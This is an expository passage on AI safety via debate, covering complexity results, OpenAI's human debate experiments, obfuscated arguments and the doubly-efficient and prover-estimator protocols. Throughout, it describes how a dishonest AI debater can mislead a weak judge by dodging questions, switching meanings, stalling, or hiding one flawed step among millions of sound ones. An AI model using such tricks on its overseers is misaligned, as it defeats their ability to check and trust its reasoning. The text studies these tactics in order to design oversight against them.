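Halving also works for long simulations. Alice states the result and the halfway state, Bob picks the half that contains an error, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step. The simulation has to be deterministic. If each step includes random noise, Alice can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. Fixing the random seed in advance makes the theorem hold again, but Irving and colleagues doubt that practical systems could learn to play the resulting game.

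### Why the proof survives any oracle

The halving argument uses the definition of a prime only in the last test, so we can replace "is prime" with a judgment that nobody knows how to formalise.

Suppose the reviewer would approve three of the eight case files, 100, 010 and 110, but Alice claims the reviewer would approve four. With a single prover, sum-check ended by requiring the reviewer's verdict on case file (5, 20, 7), which doesn't exist. In a debate, Alice might say two of the four approved files begin with 0. Only one does, so Bob picks that half. Alice then says one of the two files beginning with 00 is approved, and Bob picks that pair. Finally, Alice says the approved file is 001. The judge shows the reviewer file 001, the reviewer rejects it, and Alice loses. If the labels had 100 digits, the debate would take 100 halvings, and the reviewer would still look at only one file.

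The general proof works in the same way. The formula φ may now contain questions to an oracle, but the debaters still choose only 0s and 1s, so the judge ends up with specific questions to put to the oracle. DEBATE = PSPACE therefore relativises, which is Irving's test for whether a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety. Even the claim that a random oracle answers yes to an even number of its 2ⁿ questions was too hard to verify with a single prover, but two debaters can settle it by halving the set of questions n times and asking the oracle the one that remains.

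### Cross-examination

In 2019, a team at OpenAI tried the game with people, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* (2020). Two debaters argued about tricky physics puzzles, one honestly and the other for a wrong answer. The team wanted non-expert judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the conversation away from their weak points.

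Making the debaters focus on one claim at a time exposed another problem, which is that a dishonest debater can switch between two meanings of a term. In one puzzle, an iceberg containing a bubble of air floats in a full tub. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but water doesn't have to spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make water spill, but there is no increase. The debater uses whichever meaning makes the challenged step true, and the honest debater struggles to explain the trick within the 250 characters allowed for an argument.

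The team's remedy is *cross-examination*. Bob may question a copy of Alice restored to the moment she made a claim, and quote the answer to the judge. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument Bob will attack. If it answers "only the ice", Bob attacks the conclusion that water spills. If it answers "ice and air", he attacks the claim about displacement. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only what Bob quotes.

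In theory, this raises the reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Take the problem of covering a floor 2⁴⁰ tiles long and wide so that touching edges match. An ordinary debate can't handle the layout, because it is too long to write down and Alice can change her mind about any tile that Bob hasn't mentioned yet. With cross-examination, the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice claims that a valid layout exists.
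2. Bob may ask fresh copies of Alice, "Which tile is at position (x, y)?" Each copy starts from the moment of the claim and sees no other question, so the answers to all possible questions make up one layout.
3. If no valid layout exists, two neighbouring tiles in Alice's layout must clash. Bob works out where.
4. Bob asks one copy about the first tile and another about the second, and shows the judge both answers.

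If the copies answer partly at random, Bob can repeat his questions until he gets either the clash or two different answers about the same tile. If a valid layout does exist, Alice can choose one before making the claim, and every copy then answers from it.

The two provers behind MIP = NEXP have to encode their layout algebraically because the verifier can only check at random. In a debate, Bob finds the clash, so no encoding is needed and the result still holds relative to an oracle. For instance, if the oracle were a reviewer who decided which tiles could be neighbours, the judge would only have to ask her about one pair. But debate makes the stronger assumption that one debater is trying to expose the other, whereas MIP = NEXP holds even if both provers work together to deceive the verifier.

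Barnes and colleagues suspect that the game may have no stable solution for training to reach. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one model and a team loses if its members choose different moves. Teammates need to predict each other's moves, but their opponents can predict whatever they can. Barnes and colleagues also worry about a debater who is too evasive to be caught in a contradiction. If a copy of Alice won't say whether it accepts some claim, Bob can at least quote the refusal when Alice later relies on that claim.

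### Other alignment proposals by complexity class

Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, applied the same kind of analysis to other proposals. He assumes that the human can solve every problem in P and nothing harder, that models can be arbitrarily powerful, and that training has found an optimal one. A proposal reaches a class if the human has a polynomial-time strategy that makes the optimal model answer every question in that class correctly. His follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, corrected the list:

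| Class | Proposals shown to reach it |
|---|---|
| P | Imitation learning |
| PSPACE | Debate |
| EXP | Amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Amplification with pointers, market making with pointers |

EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and it lies between PSPACE and NEXP. R is the class of problems that some program can solve in finite time, however long. The classes in the table are lower bounds, so a proposal may cover more problems than its row shows.

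In imitation learning, a model copies what a human does. In amplification, the model imitates a human who can ask it subquestions. In recursive reward modelling, humans evaluate a model's behaviour with the help of other models. In market making, one model predicts what a human will conclude, and another is rewarded for arguments that change the prediction.

Amplification reaches EXP by breaking a long computation into short questions. Suppose a program runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps and someone asks what is in memory cell j after step i. The human asks the model what was in that cell and the cells beside it one step earlier, then applies the program's rule once. Each question is short, since i has only about 100 binary digits. The chain of questions can be up to 2¹⁰⁰ links long, but nobody has to follow it, because the proof assumes that training has made all the answers consistent. In a debate, the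 players must go through their line of argument, so it can only be polynomially long.

The pointer schemes go further by letting a message contain pointers to texts of any length, which may contain more pointers. The human can then direct a computation that uses any amount of memory while looking at only a small piece of it at a time. No real computer has unlimited memory, and the schemes need pointers that no model can tamper with.

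### Theorems or analogies?

Irving and colleagues describe their complexity arguments as "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They value the result because it suggests that the only limits could be the power of the models and people's ability to train them, rather than the judge's feedback.

Readers of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* disagreed about whether such results support even that much. One commenter pointed out that, in practice, nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P. A perfectly trained model in these schemes would solve such problems, so nobody can build one, and the safety arguments cover only perfectly trained models. Another replied that P was never a good description of what humans can do. A person can solve a logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, even though such puzzles are NP-complete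 in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is a problem in P. Hubinger accepted that real models may not reach the optimum and concluded that the proposals need guarantees that still hold when models fall short of it.

The commenter correctly identifies what the theorems leave out, but the argument doesn't show that debate fails on any given question. In a debate about the primes up to 64, Bob only needs to be able to count them. A developer also can't tell from the theorem which questions a real pair of debaters could handle. The theorem shows that the rules of the game don't prevent a weak judge from reaching the right verdict on very hard questions, so a failure has to come from the debaters, the judge or the training.

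The proofs also differ in how closely they resemble the way the methods are meant to work in practice. One commenter found the proof for debate more persuasive than those that simulate a Turing machine, because it relies on narrowing down a disagreement, which is also how real debates are supposed to encourage honesty.

### How much the judge has to read

PSPACE allows debates of polynomial length, which could still be far too long for a person to read. Complexity theorists studied a version of this problem more than two decades before anyone proposed debate for AI. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, proved a counterpart of the PCP theorem for debates. A verifier can toss about log n coins, read a constant number of bits of the debate, and decide who is right with a small chance of error.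 This works for exactly the problems in PSPACE. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, later shortened the checkable transcript to slightly more than s bits, where s is the size of a circuit that can judge the original debate.

The verifier can be extremely simple. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) gives it a fixed amount of memory, however long the input. Alone, such a verifier can't tell whether a long string of brackets is balanced. By listening to a debate and tossing a fixed number of coins, it can decide any problem in P. The prover reports what several reading heads of an imaginary machine see, and the verifier secretly tracks one of them. With ten heads, the verifier catches a false report with probability at least 1/20 in each round, so a prover that lies in every one of 100 rounds goes undetected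 with probability below 0.6%. The opponent can end a round once the prover has lied, so the prover can't use an undetected lie to prolong the debate forever.

Condon and colleagues' protocol relies on encodings, so it is no better suited to a human judge than a PCP is. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) found a simpler method that works without encodings or coin flips. They define the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the smallest number of bits the judge has to read from the input and transcript combined.

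Suppose a circuit of s logic gates computes the answer, and Alice argues that its output is 0:

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts this or gives the number of one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the output gate, he can point to that instead.
3. The judge reads Bob's number, which takes log₂ s bits, then the value of that gate and its two inputs, which takes three more.

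If the true output is 1 and Alice writes 0, some gate must be wrong. The first wrong gate has correct inputs, so its error is visible from those three bits alone. For example, the formula (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT x₃ is true when only x₂ is 1. To get the output 0 without an error at the last gate, Alice could write 0 for the OR gate. Bob points to it, and the judge sees that 0 OR 1 is not 0. If Alice's values are all correct, no gate that Bob names will show an error. The judge therefore never reads more than

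log₂ s + 3

bits. A circuit with 2³⁰ gates, about a billion, requires 33.

To extend this to everything that efficient debate can decide, Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same trick to the judge. Alice and Bob hold their ordinary debate. Alice then writes out the calculation that the judge would have made to reach a verdict, and Bob points to an error in it. The calculation has polynomial size, so finding the error takes logarithmically many bits. Conversely, a judge who reads only a·log₂ n bits can look at no more than nᵃ different places in total, even if each bit determines where to look next. The debaters can drop the rounds that the judge never looks at, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. The result is

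PSPACE/poly = the problems whose debate query complexity is O(log n)

where "/poly" means that the machine also gets a hint of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself.

The judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, a judge who reads fewer than log₂ n bits can never look at some of them. Allowing the judge to toss coins and be wrong a third of the time lowers this bound by only three bits. This doesn't contradict Condon and colleagues' theorem, because its constant number of bits doesn't include those the verifier reads from the input.

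For an input of a million bits, the judge must query at least 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 are also enough, however hard the problem is, but their method can require 43 if the judge's calculation needs a trillion gates. That is still very little to read, and proving that a problem needs much more than the minimum would be difficult. A proof that a problem in P needs log₂ n + 6 bits would also show that it has no circuit with fewer than 8n gates, and the best bound they cite for an explicit problem is about 5n.

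The judge does less work because the debaters do more. With 2³⁰ gates, Alice writes about 134 megabytes and Bob has to check all of it. The theorem allows both of them unlimited computing power and a transcript of any length. The debate can be much shorter if the circuit is shallow, but not if it is deep. In the shorter version, Alice and Bob start at the output and take turns choosing which wire to follow down until they reach one bit of the input. The judge reads one bit per layer and then that input bit.

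Counting bits also understates a person's work. Someone who reads that gate 614,203 has the value 1 needs to know what the gate stands for. If it stands for a reviewer's verdict on a case file, she needs to see the whole file, which might be 50 pages long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would change the count.

### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

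The central claim follows from the theorem if the debaters are perfect and the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues stress that it has to be tested with people. Their own first experiment used only images of handwritten digits and a machine judge.

Human judges may be unable to make even the small final judgment. They tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so if Alice opens with a popular falsehood, no single line of argument may be enough for Bob to change their minds. They may also have to judge steps they don't understand. Suppose Alice says that the first mistake in a proof of several thousand pages is on page 1,729. The judge may not know what the words on that page mean, but can sometimes see that a conclusion follows from statements both debaters accept. Alice can't keep switching to other mistakes, because she has committed to where the first one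 is.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a simplified debate in which an honest debater can lose even though neither side says anything false. The debaters take turns revealing facts, and after N facts from each side, the judge estimates the answer. If the answer depends on at most N facts, an honest debater can reveal them all. If it depends on N + 1 facts, the judge's error can be as large as possible.

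For example, suppose the question is whether all 20 parts of a machine work, and they do. The judge starts by giving each part an even chance of working. In ten rounds, the honest debater shows that ten parts work, while the opponent talks about something else. The judge then puts the chance that the other ten all work at 1 in 1,024. But the question is easy in the game of Irving and colleagues, where Alice claims that all 20 work, Bob can't name a faulty one, and Alice wins. In the simplified debate, the judge draws no conclusion from the opponent's failure to name a faulty part, and the debaters can't make general claims for each other to challenge. Kovařík and Carey think that such claims are probably critical to the success of debate.

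Some of their other examples are harder to dismiss. A dishonest debater can stall by raising problems that sound serious but have solutions, like the late passport in the holiday debate. The honest debater has to spend at least one turn answering each problem. If one takes several turns to answer, the debate may end while the judge still believes a false objection.

Debate can also mislead the judge when there isn't time to present all the evidence. Suppose ten independent arguments support a claim, each doubling its odds, and three count against it, each dividing the odds by four. Starting from even odds, all the evidence together gives 1,024 to 64, or 16 to 1 in favour. But if each side has time for only three arguments, the judge ends up at 8 to 64, or 8 to 1 against, so the side with fewer but stronger arguments wins. Irving and colleagues suggest that the honest debater could summarise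 all ten arguments and let the opponent challenge the summary, but they aren't sure this works when the evidence combines in more complicated ways than addition.

Kovařík and Carey propose a warning sign that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. If swapping the order in which the debaters speak greatly changes the outcome, the debate probably isn't leading the judge to the correct answer. Passing this test proves little, however, because in the example with ten arguments against three, the judge is wrong whoever speaks first.

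### Equally able debaters

The judge also depends on Bob being good enough to expose Alice. Suppose Alice can count the primes up to 64 but Bob can count them only in ranges of four numbers or fewer. When Alice claims 19, Bob has to guess which half contains the error in each of the first three rounds. If Alice puts the whole error in one half each time, Bob guesses right in all three rounds with probability 1/8. If the numbers go up to 2¹⁰⁰ and Bob can count ranges of up to 2²⁰, he has to guess right 79 times in a row, and his chance is below 1 in 10²³. A better judge wouldn't help, because the judge sees only the final number the debaters reach.

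Irving and colleagues propose to keep the debaters equal by using the same model for both. A developer could measure any advantage from speaking first or last, and remove it by having the debaters speak simultaneously or by running each debate twice with the roles reversed. But one debater may still have a harder task than the other, because it can be easier to hide a flaw in an argument than to find one.

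Two copies of one model may also share a false belief, and then neither has a reason to object. Barnes and colleagues told their judges to accept anything that both debaters agreed on, because at least one debater was supposed to be completely honest. They argue that how the judge behaves when both debaters are lying doesn't affect which strategy is best. It may still affect training, since a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a model little reason to become slightly more honest.

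Chen and colleagues object that it may be unrealistic to assume that the two models are equally able and that one is truthful, and they prefer to use a single prover. Even if both assumptions hold, two debaters with limited computing power may both know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the flaw.

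## Efficient debaters and the obfuscated arguments problem

In the theorem DEBATE = PSPACE, both debaters have unlimited computing power, and an honest debater may need it. Suppose Alice falsely claims that no assignment satisfies a certain logical formula with 200 variables. Bob wins if he names an assignment that satisfies it, because the judge can check it quickly. But there may be only one such assignment among about 10⁶⁰ possibilities, and Bob has to find it. A real model usually couldn't, so it would lose the debate despite being right, and training would reward Alice's false claim.

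Researchers at OpenAI expected debaters to have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano recalled in *Debate update* (2020) that the researchers had hoped a trained model would represent a hard problem in clever ways and could unpack just the part the judge needed to see. By then Barnes and Christiano thought this too optimistic, because an honest debater can know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where.

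### A false claim with a hidden flaw

Alice claims that a number N is prime, but N is the product of two secret primes, each about 300 digits long. Pierre de Fermat discovered in the 17th century that if N is an odd prime, dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by N leaves a remainder of 1. Bob can therefore show that N isn't prime by getting a different remainder. For example, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime. For a 600-digit number, the test takes about 2,000 squarings, which a laptop can do in well under a second. But the remainder 64 doesn't reveal that 91 is 7 × 13, and no publicly known method can factor a well-chosen N in a reasonable time.

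Alice now splits her claim in two, saying that N has no factor between 2 and X and none between X and the square root of N. She chooses X so that the smaller prime is about equally likely to be on either side. Bob knows that one of the two claims is false, but not which. If he could always tell, he could find the factor by halving the range about 1,000 times. He has to guess, and Alice splits the half he picks in the same way. At the end, the judge tests a single candidate. It divides N, and Alice loses, only if Bob has guessed right about 1,000 times in a row.

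Bob can tell the judge about his test, but then he has to defend a proof that the test works. Alice can reply that some step of his proof must be wrong, though she can't tell which. The judge now has two arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains a mistake but can't point to it. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument will be correct, but so will almost every step in Alice's.

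Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate. Bob could explain that finding a mistake in a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring N, so Alice's failure to find one is evidence against her. They worry about cases in which the honest debater has no such explanation, and they call the dishonest side's arguments in these cases *obfuscated arguments*. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument has only a few flawed steps among a great many sound ones, and neither knows where the flaws are.

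Barnes and Christiano also show how to build such arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, only the second is false, and otherwise only the first is. To defend "A", she picks another uncertain statement B and asserts "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". If A is true, both of these are true, and if A is false, exactly one is false. She can split "A implies F" in the same way. After 20 rounds of splitting, she has 1,048,576 statements, of which exactly one is false. If Bob checks 1,000 of them at random, he misses the false one 99.9% of the time.

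### The physics debates

The problem arose in practice during OpenAI's experiments with human debaters in 2019 and 2020, in which Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require little mathematics but a careful grasp of the concepts. One puzzle is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

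The first judges, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, tended to rush. The team later screened candidates, accepting those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. The team also made the debates more structured. In each round, both debaters gave two to four supporting claims and objected to the other's claims. The next round was about a single disputed objection, and whoever won the last round won the debate. To make this a harder test of debate, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

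This format, together with cross-examination, made it harder to dodge questions or shift between meanings. The dishonest side could still win with an argument that neither debater fully understood. Elizabeth Barnes played both sides of one debate about whether water would squirt further from one pipe than from another. She was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, by which faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure, and lower pressure in one pipe seemed to mean a shorter jet. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

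A judge might find the perpetual motion argument more convincing, but would then be weighing one whole argument against another. Debate is supposed to spare judges that task, because they probably can't do it in fields they don't understand.

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed that they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments did not look very different from obfuscated ones. In one example, an honest argument had about 30 claims when it was less than half written out, and a mistake in any one of many claims could have undermined it. The biggest disagreement over a final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, so the judge would have needed to be extremely sure of the answer to favour the honest side.

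The evidence comes from a small group working on a few puzzles, and the team hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The evidence shows that skilled people can use the trick in ordinary language, but not how often a trained model would discover it.

An expert debater may recognise the right answer from experience, or from a principle such as conservation of energy, and still be unable to find the flaw in an argument for a wrong answer. An argument that a layperson can follow step by step may have a completely different structure from the expert's reasoning, so the expert's knowledge gives no hint about which step fails. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justifiably 90% confident in many more answers than they could defend in a reasonable time with steps that a layperson could check.

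They concluded that we can trust an argument only if a more or less random search would find a flaw in it. For that, either the argument must be short or a false conclusion must need many flawed steps. Suppose Alice overstates the number of primes in a huge range by eight and spreads the extra eight evenly. If Bob can only guess which half to challenge, each guess leaves about half of the remaining errors outside the disputed range. After 20 guesses, the chance that any error is left in that range is at most 8/2²⁰, or one in 131,072.

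Debate loses most of its complexity-theoretic advantage when the debaters are limited to polynomial time. Barnes and Christiano argue that we can then trust only conclusions in MA, the class for proofs that use randomness but no interaction, which is probably no larger than NP.

One reader asked why the debaters couldn't write out their full arguments at the start and then look for mistakes in each other's. The answer was that this works only if the arguments are short enough to write down, in which case it is close to how debates would probably run in practice.

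### Doubly-efficient debate

In their 2024 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out what this approach can guarantee. They consider a task with instructions that take T steps to carry out, some of which ask for a human judgment. The debaters don't consult anyone, but predict what a person would say. Only the judge puts questions to real people. Alice claims that the result is yes, and Bob claims that it is no:

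1. Alice writes out every step of the computation, including her prediction of each human judgment.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier steps that it depends on.
3. The judge reads those steps and checks the one Bob named, asking a person at most one question. If the step is correct, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins.

As in the debate about a circuit's gates, a wrong result means at least one step is wrong. Bob finds such a step by carrying out the instructions himself and looking for the first place where his record differs from Alice's.

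Both honest strategies take time proportional to T log T, little more than doing the task once, and they win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. A cleverer Alice can hide her error better, but it must be somewhere in a record of T steps. Bob can check all of them, so in this setting refuting a lie is no harder than doing the task honestly.

The protocol also stops Alice from using the factoring trick. To show that N has no factor, she would have to write out a check of each of about 10³⁰⁰ candidates. Bob's test takes roughly ten billion elementary steps, which a computer can write out.

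### Reviewing a contract

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a model that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so the model's training signal has to take every passage into account. But paying experts to read a whole contract for each training example would be far too expensive.

Suppose a contract has 5,000 passages and the instructions list six questions about each, such as whether it gives the supplier a right that the client hasn't agreed to. The contract is acceptable only if all 30,000 answers are favourable. A lawyer who spent two minutes on each question would need 1,000 hours.

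In the debate, Alice writes out the answer she expects the lawyer to give to each question. Bob replies that one answer is wrong, because a comma in passage 3,112 lets the supplier cancel early. The judge shows the lawyer that passage, and the debate ends two minutes later.

The saving depends on the lawyer being able to judge each passage on its own. If passage 3,112 uses a term defined in passage 4, the question has to include the definition. If judging it requires reading the whole contract, one question could take days.

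The honest debater also has to predict people's answers extremely well. If Alice predicts each answer with 99.99% accuracy, she will make about three mistakes in 30,000 answers and has only a 5% chance of making none. Any mistake could let Bob defeat her even though the contract is fine. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may assume AI systems are more accurate than they are, and leave open whether approximately correct predictions could be enough. They also leave open what happens if people answer some questions wrongly, since a dishonest debater could seek out those questions.

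During training, human work is limited to the judge's questions, however long the computation is. Once the model is in use, the debate continues without people, and the developer accepts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

### When people disagree

Two lawyers may give different answers about the same passage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also treat a human judgment as random, as if the judge had asked a person picked at random. This gives Alice a new way to cheat. If 75% of lawyers would approve a passage, either answer is believable, so she could always choose the one that suits her.

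To prevent this, the debaters draw each answer together, using copies that can't see the rest of the debate:

1. Alice states the probability p that the answer is yes.
2. She asks a copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a copy of Alice for another.
3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is at most p, the answer is yes, and otherwise it is no.
4. If Bob thinks that p is wrong, he can stop the debate. The judge then puts the question to many people, and Alice loses if the share who say yes is too far from p.
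5. If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step decides it.

For example, if p is 0.75 and the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3, which becomes 0.3, so the answer is yes. As long as one number is random and the other doesn't depend on it, the result is also random, so neither debater can steer it.

Alice can still shift each probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect. Over a long computation these shifts could add up, so the theorem requires the computation to be *K-Lipschitz*. Let O be the true distribution of human answers and O′ any other. For every input, the computation M has to satisfy

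|P(M says yes with O) − P(M says yes with O′)| < K · (the largest difference in P(yes) between O and O′ on any question)

So if no answer's probability changes by more than 1%, the probability of the final result changes by less than K%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast the average of people's answers with their parity, which is whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. Suppose 1,000 people are all certain to answer no, and then each becomes 0.1% likely to answer yes. The average barely moves, but the chance that an odd number say yes jumps from 0 to 43%. They argue that a result this sensitive is hardly meaningful, because there will always be small errors in estimating what people think.

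The rule for the contract is nearly as sensitive. The contract always passes if every answer is certain to be favourable, but passes only 5% of the time if each answer is favourable with probability 99.99%, so K must be at least 9,500. The number of human judgments grows with K², so asking all 30,000 questions would take fewer judgments.

A less strict rule lowers K. If at least 95% of lawyers agree on every question, and the instructions ask what the majority of a panel of 1,000 would say, K is about 3. Large panels don't take up any lawyers' time, because the debaters only have to predict the panels' answers.

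These are the guarantees, leaving out constant factors, where S is the amount of memory the computation uses and l is the length of a question to a person:

| Human answers | Cross-examination | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Fixed | Yes | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Random, K-Lipschitz | Yes | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

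In the first row, Alice gives the state of the computation at its halfway point and Bob picks one of the two halves, as in the debates about simulations. The judge has to read about log T complete states, so this is practical only if the computation needs little memory.

With random answers, the honest side is guaranteed to win only 60% of the time, but the developer can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict, which is wrong at most about 2% of the time with 101 independent debates. The constants in the published proof are a bigger problem, because with them the judge collects about 20 million answers when Bob objects, even if K is 1. A more careful analysis would probably greatly reduce this number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem in Lean, with different constants.

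### Letting the model propose the solution

So far, the debaters have had instructions to follow. In the version *with a witness*, Alice first proposes a solution, and the two debate whether it passes a set of checks. This solution, the witness, could be the contract itself or a research plan. In the paper's example, someone asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and the model produces a plan for reviewing the studies, a justification for each step, and the results. Alice might claim that 75% of experts would find a clear flaw in a study she has left out. If Bob objects, the judge asks the experts about that study.

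The guarantees are essentially the same, but they don't cover finding the solution. An honest Alice can efficiently defend a good contract once she has one, but drafting it may be much harder. If she loses, the judge learns only that this contract fails the checks, and another contract might still be acceptable.

### The price of writing everything out

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by giving up recursion, in which the debaters expand only the part of an argument they disagree about. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use a software example to show what is lost. One model writes a large change to a program, and another reviews it. In a recursive debate, the reviewer might claim that a function returns the wrong value. The coder traces the function, and the reviewer disputes what one library call does. The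 coder cites the documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system uses a different version of the library, which a person can quickly check.

Without recursion, the coder has to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The reviewer then has to check this documentation, even though almost nobody else will read most of it.

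For some knowledge, the complete argument may be too long even for an AI to write. A model may have learned a quick and reliable rule from its training data, while a justification that people could follow might have to go through a large part of that data. A version that people can judge should still exist, since human judgment and the model's are both computations, and standard models of computation can simulate each other with only a polynomial slowdown. But if the model needs t steps, a polynomial slowdown could mean that the human version needs t¹⁰⁰, which is too many to write out.

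### Two oracles

A single oracle can't represent this gap, because it gives the debaters and the judge the same judgments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up to the paper, therefore adds a second. Oracle H stands for human judgment and oracle D for the AI's intuition. Each can answer yes, no or "don't know". D can answer every question that H can, and some that H can't. The model also assumes that a longer computation using only H can reproduce any answer from D.

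With this setup, the debaters can try recursion again:

1. Alice writes out the short version of the argument, which relies on D.
2. Bob names a step that he says is wrong.
3. Alice expands that step into a longer computation that relies only on H.
4. Bob names a wrong step in the expansion.
5. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

Suppose the short version has a million steps and each step expands into another million. Alice then writes two million steps instead of a trillion. With more levels, the savings would be even larger.

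Unfortunately, Alice can build her argument from questions to which D's answer is "don't know". She answers each one yes or no anyway, making exactly one answer wrong. In the factoring example, each question would be whether a certain interval contains a factor of N. Bob also relies on D, so he can't tell which step to name. He would have to expand all million steps, which brings the number of steps back to a trillion. The problem comes from the limits of the AI's intuition, so better human judges wouldn't solve it unless they could answer questions that the AI can't.

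Bob could try to expose Alice's bluff with a problem he has already solved. He multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether certain intervals contain a factor of the product. If the copy says that none of them does, he reveals the factor. But the copy could say "I don't know". That answer would count against Alice only if Bob could show that his problem was as hard as hers, and nobody has found a general way to do that.

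For some problems, Bob can't create an example with a known solution, because doing so would be as hard as solving the original problem. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, such as a long string of zeros. Prover-estimator debate, the later protocol that made recursion possible again, has Bob assign probabilities to Alice's claims instead of choosing one to attack.

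## Prover-estimator debate

In the debates described so far, Bob wins by pointing to the flawed part of Alice's argument. An obfuscated argument defeats him because he can't tell which part that is. In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong, which is hard if she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

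Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in 2025 and corrected a mistake in its central definition in July 2026.

### One debate, round by round

Suppose Alice claims that a drug lowers blood pressure. There are twelve studies of the drug, and everyone accepts that it works if more than half of them are sound and favour it. A debate with d splits of q subclaims each goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small opening payment in proportion to the probability Bob gave to her answer.
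2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. He can include links between them, such as "exactly one of these is false".
4. These estimates imply a probability for the claim itself. If it differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses as much.
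5. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged. It becomes the new claim, and they return to step 2.
6. After d splits, Alice again names a direction, and a human judges the one subclaim that is left. She gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability is from the verdict.

The stakes grow by a factor of ρ at each step, and Bob loses whatever Alice gains. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the payoff is at most 1/256 at the opening, then 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 at the splits, and 1 at the human verdict.

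In the drug debate, Bob might start with an estimate of 30%. Alice says this is too low and lists the twelve studies. If Bob's estimates for the studies make it 80% likely that more than half favour the drug, he has contradicted himself, and Alice gains the difference of 0.5 multiplied by 1/64.

### What a hidden flaw earns

Now suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. One subclaim is false, but neither debater can tell which, as with the intervals in the factoring example. Bob knows the claim is false and has given it a probability of 0%.

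He now says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He gives every subclaim a probability of 90% and the whole claim still gets 0%, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. She picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. If a human then judges it, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, which averages to zero. She also averages zero if she says that 90% is too high.

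If she splits again and hides the flaw among ten smaller subclaims, Bob's doubt about each one falls to 1%, and after another split to 0.1%. He never has to find the flaw, whereas in the older recursive debate he would have had to guess the right branch at every split.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives a less tidy example, in which Alice submits a change to a program as one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where they are. Bob can give low probabilities to Alice's claims about the code, and she can't reliably say which of those probabilities are unreasonable.

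### Stability

A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a true claim by doubting each subclaim so slightly that no single estimate looks very wrong. The protocol therefore guarantees a reward only for arguments whose conclusion can't change much in probability when the probability of every subclaim changes slightly.

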